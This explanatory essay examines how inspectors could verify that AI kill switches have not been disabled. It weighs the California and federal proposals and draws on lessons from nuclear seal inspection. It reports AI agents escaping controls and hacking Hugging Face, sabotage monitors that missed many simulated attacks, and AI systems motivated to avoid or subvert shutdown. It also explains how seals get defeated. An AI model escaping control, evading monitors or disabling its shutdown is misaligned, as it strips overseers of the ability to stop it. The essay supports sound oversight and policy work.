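# Verifying that AI shutdown mechanisms have not been disabled, using lessons from arms control

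## What an outside inspector would have to confirm

An AI shutdown mechanism is any technical means of stopping an AI system, from revoking its passwords to cutting the power to its chips. Journalists and politicians usually call it a kill switch. Interest grew in July 2026, after AI agents from the company OpenAI escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since overhauled its emergency procedures, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, the broadcaster DW reported. California's governor has asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

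A company that installs a shutdown mechanism can later disconnect it, as can several other people, so anyone outside the company who relies on the mechanism needs a way to check it. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the questions an official would face when ordering a shutdown. One is how anybody will verify that the shutdown worked, which the guide does not answer.

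Any such check involves a host, whose site or system is examined, and an inspector, the outside party that examines it. Under a national law, the host would be a company and the inspector a regulator or an auditor. Under a treaty, the host could be a state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. They wrote mainly about states, but note that the same approaches could be used to regulate companies.

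### Six places to stop an AI system

A large commercial model runs on many machines at once and reaches its users by several routes, so no single switch can shut it down. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the shutdown options by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who is not always the developer. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For a model that runs in data centres, the levels are roughly as follows.

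| Where | Narrow action | Broad action | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from all customers | The developer, and each cloud company that resells the model |
| Agent credentials | Revoke one agent's keys | Suspend a customer's whole account | The customer running the agent, or its software supplier |
| Serving software | Stop one running copy | Unload the model from every server | Whoever operates the servers: the developer, a cloud company or both |
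| Network | Block one address | Disconnect a data centre | The data-centre operator and its network carriers |
| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disable a whole cluster | The data-centre operator; under some proposals, a licensing authority too |
| Power supply | Switch off one rack | Cut power to the site | The data-centre operator and the electricity company |

In June 2026, Anthropic, a US developer, shut off access to two of its models. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or its sibling, Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

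Anthropic could close its own apps and programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' software calls the model. But it also sold Fable 5 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it had to ask another company to carry out part of the shutdown. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, announced that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The restart was split in the same way, with Anthropic reopening its own products on 1 July and promising to restore access through the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

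An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and often its own passwords. AWS (2026) advertised Fable 5 as able to run for extended periods on complex work without intervention. Withdrawing the model prevents such an agent from choosing its next step, but a program it has already started may keep running under the agent's credentials, which belong to the customer. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes tools that revoke an agent's tokens and keys and isolate it from the rest of the network. These tools run in a separate control system, outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot override them. Axios reported that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells such a tool, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

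The measures further down the table apply regardless of who the user is. The serving software loads the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto the chips and passes users' requests to them. If an operator stops that software, the computation ends for everyone on those servers. Cutting the network isolates the machines but leaves them computing. Cutting the power stops the computation, provided the backup supply is also cut. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and said, "You literally unplug a cable."

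The chips themselves could also carry a control. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. Engineers call such a design fail-closed. It is much further from use than the cable. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the readiness of many ways to enforce a halt. They saw no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI at the data-centre level. They gave controls built into chips and controls in software their lowest grade, for ideas that lack even working prototypes. They also thought software controls might be easier to subvert.

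Cutting the power to a cloud data centre would stop the work of many customers, so an official who wants to stop one model will hesitate to do it. This makes the power supply less useful to check than an inspector might think, even though it is simple, physical and hard to dispute. People are most likely to use the narrow switches near the top of the table, which are software that the host can change at any time.

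### Four different claims

"The shutdown mechanism is in place" can mean at least four things: that the mechanism exists (presence), that it works (function), that nobody has altered it (integrity), and that it reaches every running copy of the system (coverage). An inspector needs separate evidence for each.

The presence of a shutdown mechanism is the easiest thing to confirm. The inspector can read the documentation, look at the code or go to the breaker. But a mechanism can be present and still fail, as can the monitoring that should trigger a shutdown. Anthropic, for example, uses automated monitors to look for sabotage by its own models. It tested them on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials each. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight of the 40 every time. Confirming that the monitors were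 installed and running would not have revealed these failures.

Showing that a shutdown mechanism works requires a test, and an outsider ran one during the Fable 5 shutdown. Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed at 9:01 pm that he could still use the model, although Anthropic's statement was already public. He then ran a script that sent the model a one-word greeting about once a minute (Willison, 2026). Attempt 36 got a reply just before 9:58 pm, and attempt 37, a minute later, got an error message that the model was not available. The model had kept answering for nearly an hour after the announcement. Anthropic had written only that it was removing access, which was true, but an inspector who took the announcement as proof of shutdown would have been wrong for that hour.

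Willison's test took little effort and needed no cooperation from Anthropic, but it established only that one account had lost access by one route. An error message comes from the software that receives requests, so a user cannot tell from it whether the model is still running on the chips. The timing is also not much help in judging how fast the mechanism works. More than four and a half hours passed between the directive and the cutoff, and the government had first telephoned at 1 pm with a demand to take the models down within 90 minutes, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Some of that time went on argument, and an outsider cannot tell how much was spent deciding and how much switching the models off.

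A shutdown mechanism has integrity if nobody has altered or bypassed it since its last test. If an engineer bypasses it the day after it passes, the test result is no longer evidence that it works. A mechanism can also keep its integrity but lose its function, for example, if the seal on a cabinet is unbroken but the switch inside controls servers the company has since retired. Confirming integrity lets inspectors test less often, because if the mechanism worked once, and neither it nor the system around it has changed, it very probably still works.

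This reasoning suits a breaker better than software, because AI companies change their systems constantly, and for good reasons. While Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July, Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests, so the service that came back was different from the one that went down. Since an inspector cannot demand that nothing change between visits, they have to show that none of the changes affected the shutdown mechanism, which is much harder than showing that nothing changed.

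A successful test can mislead most about coverage, meaning whether the shutdown reached every deployment of the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is limited to a small group of approved users. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while the public still had to wait a day for Fable 5. Anyone who repeated Willison's test that day would have got a refusal from Fable 5 while other customers were using the same model through Mythos 5. This was not evasion, because everyone involved had approved it, but the test would have given the same result if it had been.

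The cloud route raises a smaller version of the problem. AWS posted its notice about the two models at 9:26 pm, half an hour before Willison lost access through Anthropic, according to a status-tracking site's copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice records Anthropic's request to revoke access but gives no time when any AWS customer was cut off. To confirm that the shutdown covered every copy of the models, an inspector would have needed a test account on every route and some way to see any copies Anthropic might run for its own staff, which customer accounts can't reach.

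Copies of the model may also exist outside the host's control. Anyone who obtains the file containing a model's weights can run the model on suitable hardware elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues write that if powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging. Vermeer, who thinks a local cutoff is trivial, told Hall that a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". A company's shutdown mechanism could work perfectly and show no trace of tampering, yet be unable to stop a stolen copy.

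### Who might disable it

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on who might want to fake it. For example, a log on the company's own server that records a successful shutdown test every week is worth less if the company might want to fake it.

If the company itself is suspected of disabling the shutdown mechanism, its log is very weak evidence because the company writes it. The company need not have a sinister motive. Shutting down a system disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. An engineer who has dealt with two false alarms may also bypass the mechanism and forget to restore it. An inspector therefore wants evidence that the company did not produce, such as a test on a date the inspector picks or a seal the inspector attached.

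When an insider acts against the company's wishes, the company wants the truth as much as the inspector does. The same log then becomes useful, as long as the insider cannot edit it. Ordinary internal controls also help, such as requiring two people to approve any change to the mechanism.

When an intruder breaks in over the network, the company and the inspector are again on the same side, but neither can trust what the affected machines report. The shutdown mechanism may itself attract the attack. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, on a proposal for chips that need a renewable licence to run, warned that a switch in the chip could give hackers "a juicy target". An intruder might want to trigger a shutdown rather than prevent one. Physical evidence is more valuable in these cases because a remote intruder cannot physically reach the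 equipment.

A state host is the hardest human adversary for an inspector. It controls the territory and the police, and it may also control the electricity company and the data centre. It can give a well-funded laboratory months to find ways to defeat the inspector's seals. It can also run a second, undeclared data centre, in which case everything the inspector confirms at the first one may be accurate but irrelevant.

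The last party that might disable the shutdown mechanism is the AI system itself. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* explains that many goals would give an advanced system a reason to avoid being turned off, and this idea already has some experimental support. The weekly log is therefore good evidence only if it is stored on equipment that the system cannot write to.

A few surprise tests a year might be enough to guard against a careless company, but to guard against a government, the inspector would probably need people on site. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet.

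### Why the usual comparison is nuclear

Nuclear arms control is the usual model because its inspectors have worked for decades under the same three handicaps: they distrust the host, the host has secrets to protect, and they must rely on seals and cameras during the long periods between visits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that both fields involve well-resourced adversaries and the control of both government and corporate activity. Secrecy has blocked inspection before. Soviet objections to on-site visits held up agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies, afraid for their trade secrets, lobbied against a verification protocol for biological weapons, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. Other treaties offer less to copy. The ban on biological weapons has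 no formal verification, and nobody has ever used the right to "challenge inspections" under the chemical weapons treaty, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems, but an earlier one repeatedly missed undeclared sites because it focused on the sites that states had declared. Nuclear inspectors also rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. A shutdown mechanism is easier to verify than that because inspectors can physically measure whether a rack of chips has powered down, although such a measurement can't show whether the serving software is still the version they approved.

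## What California's order and the US AI Kill Switch Act ask to be verified

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to keep a means of shutting down their models. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, told state officials to study a similar requirement. Neither has yet imposed that requirement on any company. They differ most on when an outsider would check the shutdown mechanism. The California order envisages a verifier who keeps testing it, whereas the federal bill guarantees an inspection only after the government has ordered a shutdown and the company has reported carrying it out.

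### The Hugging Face incident and an earlier bill

Both texts came out after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agent responsible combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI said it had been prompting models to attempt complex attacks in an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's own testers were running the agent, so cutting off customers' access would not have stopped it.

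The preamble to Newsom's order describes AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances for months before anyone noticed. Even a perfect shutdown mechanism is useless if nobody knows to use it, so a verifier has to check the monitoring as well. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

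California came close to a shutdown law in 2024, when Newsom vetoed the Legislature's *SB 1047*. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check their compliance. According to the Legislature's digest, their duties included being able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. The first audits would have fallen in the year of the Hugging Face break-in.

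After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis calls it a "light-touch approach" built on transparency. Large developers must publish safety protocols, but the law sets no particular standard for their contents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and having government bodies verify their claims. A company can therefore choose how to describe its shutdown procedure, or how little to promise. The September order revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

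### California: a switch that somebody keeps testing

Newsom's order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the AI safety laws and to address whether those changes were technically feasible and likely to work. One proposal was a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most advanced ones. An independent verification organization, a private body the state would certify to examine AI systems, would check on an "ongoing" basis that the switch works.

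Under this clause, creating the switch establishes presence, and checking that it works establishes function. The word "ongoing" also gives some protection to integrity, because frequent tests limit how long a broken switch can go unnoticed. If the verifier tests it every month, a fault can last about a month before a test exposes it. This works well against carelessness, but less well against a company that knows the date of the test and can reconnect the switch that morning. The order sets no interval and leaves open who picks the date.

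Coverage is the weakest part because it is unclear whether a switch "for frontier models" must shut down every copy, including those in other companies' clouds and those that staff use internally, or only the public service.

Two other proposals on the list would help. One would place verifiers inside the developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits. Verifiers on site are more likely to hear that engineers have rebuilt the serving software, and can then ask to repeat the test. The other would have verifiers check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already file, which would at least show whether the written shutdown plan matches the real one.

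The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a requirement for "verified risk-containment protocols" that would let companies shut down their models, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends independent testing through training, development and deployment. This scope matters because the OpenAI agent escaped during a test, and a rule that applied only from release would not have covered the agent's unreleased half. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story by the news organisation CalMatters, adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down.

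Verifying a protocol provides different evidence from demonstrating a shutdown. An auditor can verify a protocol at a desk by checking that it names the right people and systems. A demonstration requires switching something off, and is evidence that the mechanism works, at least on that day and for whatever the company switched off. Newsom had asked about feasibility, and his summary presents the duty as one the law can impose, but it describes no test for meeting it. The four outside experts on the panel were a former Google and Twitter executive and three professors who work on the governance of technology, which may be why the recommendations give more detail about who should verify than about how.

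California will probably start certifying verifiers in the middle of 2027 at the earliest. Newsom signed SB 813, which creates the certification system, in September 2026, but his order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures. Verifiers can hardly apply before they know the criteria. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors, and a second deadline in the order, 1 December 2027, appears to be for that registry. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California could therefore have a law requiring a working switch before it has certified anyone to test one.

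Verifiers also rely on AI companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to the Lost Coast Outpost story. The panel's answer is to license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider having officials assign the work. Assignment seems the most useful of these for testing a shutdown mechanism, because a verifier that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to agree to a convenient date and an easy test.

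The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This is a smaller step than the shutdown power, but it may do more than any of the other recommendations to keep shutdown mechanisms intact. If an engineer bypasses a switch, a contractor may well notice months before a verifier does.

### The federal bill: what the company must be able to do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and update them each year. Its main provisions relate to the four claims as follows.

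| Provision | What it would require | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | The company can stop the model running, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down | Presence |
| Incident report | The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it | Loss of integrity, if the AI itself subverted the mechanism |
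| Emergency order | The company carries out the order, preserves evidence and confirms that it has complied | Function, on the company's word |
| Audit | The department checks that the company complied with the order | Function and coverage, for that one shutdown |
| Investigation | The department may take sworn testimony and subpoena documents | Any of the four, if officials choose to ask |

The first row lists ending user access and stopping "inference" (running a trained model to produce output) as separate capabilities. A company therefore could not comply merely by sending error messages to customers. Inference includes a company's internal use of the model. The bill would also have the department consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and weigh the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical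 infrastructure.

The duty would fall on few companies. The AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices to develop. The company must offer it to outsiders and, together with its affiliates, must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that resells a model could also qualify if it earned that much, which would widen coverage. A new laboratory with a very capable model and few customers would not qualify, although the department could change the definitions through its annual rules.

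The bill's definitions fit the events behind it badly. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and the dispute over Anthropic's models. But a "covered incident" must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agent was taking part in an evaluation. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. A company's lawyers could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. In the Anthropic case, the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That would be hard to call an incident, because researchers had found a weakness and the model had not yet hurt anybody. The printed bill is dated 13 July, ten days before its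 introduction, so its drafters may have settled the wording before they knew much about the break-in.

### The audit comes after the order

The bill's strongest verification clause applies late in the response to an incident. Once the department determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order the company to act. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department is required to verify compliance only "upon a confirmation", through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review.

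This is a good check on a single shutdown. It is compulsory, inspectors can visit the site, and the company has to keep the records they will need. Inspectors could find out whether the model was still running on a second cloud or for the company's own staff. Preserving the weights makes their work slightly harder, because they have to show that nobody is running the file rather than that nobody has it, but investigators will want the weights to learn what went wrong.

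No clause requires anyone to inspect the shutdown mechanism before the department orders a shutdown. If an engineer bypassed the mechanism in March and the order came in September, the government would learn of the bypass during the emergency. The company would not have to report it either. The bill counts it as an incident when an AI system subverts its shutdown mechanism or when anyone sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, but not when an engineer disconnects the mechanism before any such instruction is given.

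The department's investigative powers fill part of this gap. They apply to the whole section of law the bill would create, including the duty to maintain the capability, and they do not depend on an order. An official could ask a company at any time for the results of its last shutdown test and question the responsible engineer under oath. That might be enough with a careless company, and an employee is less likely to cover for colleagues if lying is a crime. But a subpoena yields only documents that exist, and the bill does not require companies to run tests or keep the results. A company that wanted to deceive the department would also be supplying the documents itself.

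It is also unclear whether officials could use these powers to visit a site. The audit clause names on-site inspection, but the investigation clause mentions only testimony, documents and "an investigation". A company could argue that Congress meant to allow inspections only after an order, and the department could argue that an investigation naturally includes a visit. Even if the department won, it would not have to investigate, but it must audit after an order, so with limited staff it would probably do the audits first.

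CISA could close much of the gap by writing rules that treat a capability as "maintained" only if the company regularly tests it in front of an outsider. It is hard to predict whether the courts would accept that reading, because the bill lists what the rules must require and does not include testing. The bill does tell CISA to publish, within 180 days, standards for shutting down AI systems, but these would be voluntary. It would be safer for Congress to let the department use the audit clause without waiting for an order.

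The penalties follow the same pattern as the audit. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A violation that is minor or results from a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company that takes the full 30 days to fix a defect in the capability would therefore avoid up to $60 million in penalties, plus any that would have built up before discovery.

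This grace period makes sense because engineers change AI systems all the time and will sometimes break the shutdown mechanism by accident. A company fined for every fault it found would have a reason to stop looking. But the 30 days start at discovery, and the bill does not specify whose discovery counts. A company that never tests its mechanism will not discover the fault, so the period never begins. A deliberate bypass should not qualify as a technical defect, but an inspector who finds a disconnected control may be unable to tell whether someone disconnected it on purpose. Regular outside tests, as in California's proposal, would make the grace period much less risky because faults would be found sooner.

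### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Most of the public argument has been about the power to order a shutdown rather than the duty to keep a switch. In September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the attempt failed. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that sided with Paul, reported that the senator had objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better.

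Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill answers the first two questions. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the action must be proportionate to the incident. The objection has force on the third question because a covered incident includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers many ordinary mistakes by AI agents, and the Secretary would decide which of them justified an order.

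A government could also use the power against a company it dislikes. Supporters can reply that the government already shuts down models without such a law. In June it did so through export controls, which Ted Lieu's office calls an awkward use of an export law, and a dedicated law would at least come with a procedure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These protections are weak for a business that loses its main product overnight, because a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order and counts as denied if the department fails to answer within five days. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but those voters may not want this department to decide when companies use it.

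The opposite objection is that companies should not decide for themselves. Newsom compared the current arrangement to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". California's panel would still leave the first decision to the company, and the state could step in only if the company refused to contain its system, according to the Lost Coast Outpost. This seems reasonable, since the company will usually know first and can act fastest. But if both the state and federal governments had the power to intervene, a company might receive a federal order to slow a model down and a state order to switch it off.

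In both schemes, the government can give an order but does not hold the switch. This avoids creating a government control that hackers could seize, but the government then depends on the company to obey and on an inspector to check whether it did. Under the federal bill, the department that gave the order would also be the inspector, so it would have some interest in finding that its order had worked. It would have to report to Congress on the incident and the actions it ordered, but the report would not have to include the audit's result, and the bill exempts the company's nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information requests. Under California's plan, state officials would give the order and licensed verifiers would test the switch.

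## Seals on nuclear material and how often they have been defeated

A verifier who tests a shutdown mechanism once a month learns nothing about the days in between. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem between visits, which are sometimes years apart, and they often use seals to deal with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. It cannot post an inspector beside every cask of spent fuel, so its inspectors establish what is in the cask, close it and attach a seal. If the seal is intact when they return, they can rely on their earlier check instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, and reports that it verified 26,000 seals in 2023.

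A tamper-indicating seal is meant to reveal entry, not prevent it. Anyone with wire cutters can get past a typical one, but the next inspector will find the cut wire. When North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, the seals worked, because the agency knew that someone had broken them. A seal fails only if someone gets in and the inspector later finds nothing wrong. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) calls this defeating a seal, and defines it as removing the seal and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US national laboratories, spent nearly two decades trying to defeat seals and succeeded with every type it reported on.

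### How inspectors use a seal

The IAEA's traditional seal is the metal cap, a copper and brass device no larger than a coin, which dates from the 1960s. Each cap has random scratches and smears of solder on its inside surface, and the agency keeps an image of them to identify the seal, according to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes the rest of the procedure. The inspector runs a wire around the item, brings the ends together in the base of the seal and snaps the cap on. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the marks inside the cap with the stored image to confirm that it is the same seal the inspector attached.

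That match alone does not prove the container stayed shut. The handbook treats the container, the wire and the seal as a single system, and inspectors have to examine all three, because someone could get in through the side of the container without touching the seal. For some containers, the agency scans the surface with a laser and compares the pits, dents and corrosion with an earlier scan.

The metal cap is cheap and simple, and an inspector can attach it quickly, which matters in a radioactive area. But the agency can use each one only once, the comparison is laborious, and the result comes only after the inspector has left the site.

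The fibre-optic seal, called COBRA, can be checked in place instead of being sent to Vienna. It uses a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of a wire. When the inspector closes the seal, the ends of the fibres form a random pattern. The inspector shines a light into the bundle and photographs the pattern, then does the same on the next visit and compares the two pictures. COBRA costs more than a conventional loop seal and takes longer to install, and it has remained less widely used than the metal cap. The IAEA was using about 1,200 COBRA seals a year, compared with about 18,000 metal caps, according to Hymel (2014), in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*.

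Unlike these two seals, an electronic seal shows the inspector when someone opened it. The agency's main model for many years, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second to confirm that the loop is closed. It records the date, time and duration of every opening. The inspector reads the record with a dedicated device, or the agency collects it remotely. The seal authenticates its messages with secret keys, which it erases if anyone opens its housing. It suits places that people must enter occasionally, because the inspector can compare each recorded opening with the reason the site gives for it.

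The field-verifiable passive seal, the newest passive type, is meant to replace the metal cap altogether. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has patterns etched into its parts, and needs neither tools nor a battery. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it, and the software sends them to Vienna with the seal's location. On the next visit, a handheld reader takes new photographs and compares them with the originals, so the inspector learns the result on the spot. According to the IAEA, the reader also records who attached the seal and when, which staff used to do by hand. This may be as useful as the new materials, because a mix-up in the records can make a seal as worthless as a cut wire can.

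In 2021, the IAEA verified 27,900 seals, of which over 17,000 were passive and most of the rest presumably electronic. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the field-verifiable seal is still gradually replacing the metal cap. A new electronic seal has also begun to replace EOSS, and by mid-2025 it was in use at eight facilities in four countries. The same report puts the availability of the agency's electronic seals, cameras and other field systems above 99.9%. That figure tracks breakdowns, so a seal that someone had defeated without leaving a trace would count as available.

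### What the Los Alamos and Argonne team found

Johnston's team included physicists, technicians, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairman. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94 seals. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced early on that defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 seals and described 289 attacks, at least one for each seal. Again, the team defeated every seal quickly, using low-tech methods available to almost anyone.

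*Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) has the fullest results, covering 244 seal designs. They ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest.

| Results for 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
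| Extra cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of seals took much more time or money to defeat. Across 393 attacks, a seal's price was only weakly correlated with the time needed to defeat it (a correlation of 0.10) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in that time. Each extra dollar in price added about a quarter of a second. The correlation between how advanced a seal's technology was and the time needed to defeat it was only slightly higher, at 0.19.

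About 19% of the designs, or roughly 46, had some role in nuclear safeguards. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) separately reported that they had also quickly defeated at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world. They added that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

These results are alarming, but they don't show that a cheat could open any IAEA seal unnoticed in 43 seconds. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the times are for someone who had practised the attack. They cover only the time spent at the container, and at a real site the attacker would also have to reach it, perhaps past a camera. The team was also developing its own seals, which gave it some interest in finding fault with existing ones.

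It is harder to decide what counts as a successful attack, because whether an attack goes undetected depends on how carefully someone inspects the seal afterwards. A guard who glances at a serial number may miss an attack that laboratory staff in Vienna could detect by comparing the inside of the cap with a photograph. Johnston and Warner raise this problem when they ask which inspection procedure to test a seal against. Their averages cover a wide range of commercial and government seals, so they are better evidence about seals in general than about the IAEA's strongest ones.

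According to the agency's handbook, an independent body assesses every authorised sealing system for vulnerabilities so that the agency can reduce them. This is the right practice, but Johnston warns against treating such an assessment as proof that a seal is secure. He thinks every security device has many vulnerabilities, and that an assessment that finds none is worthless and should be redone. The 2010 figures predate the field-verifiable seal and the new electronic seal, so they don't show whether either is harder to defeat. The earlier record gives little reason to assume that they are just because they are newer.

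### Why the procedure matters more than the device

The usual reply to these findings is that a seal's effectiveness depends on how people use it, and Johnston agrees. He calls the procedures around a seal its use protocol, which covers everything from buying and storing seals to training inspectors and deciding what to do about a suspicious one. He argues that defeating a seal mainly means fooling people, even when an automated reader checks the seal.

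The team's figures support this. According to Argonne National Laboratory, 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. These more often involved changing how people installed and inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. The better seals were therefore mostly ordinary seals used by people who knew how an attacker would try to defeat them and had seen examples. Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made the simple changes.

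General expertise does not seem to be enough to detect tampering. At a 2006 symposium on security seals, 71 tamper-detection experts examined consumer packages and tried to identify the ones that a college student on Johnston's team had tampered with. The student had used only low-tech methods, yet the experts did no better than chance. These were not nuclear seals, and nothing suggests that the experts had trained on those particular attacks. But it would be unwise to assume that a good auditor, given a bag of seals and a short briefing, would do better.

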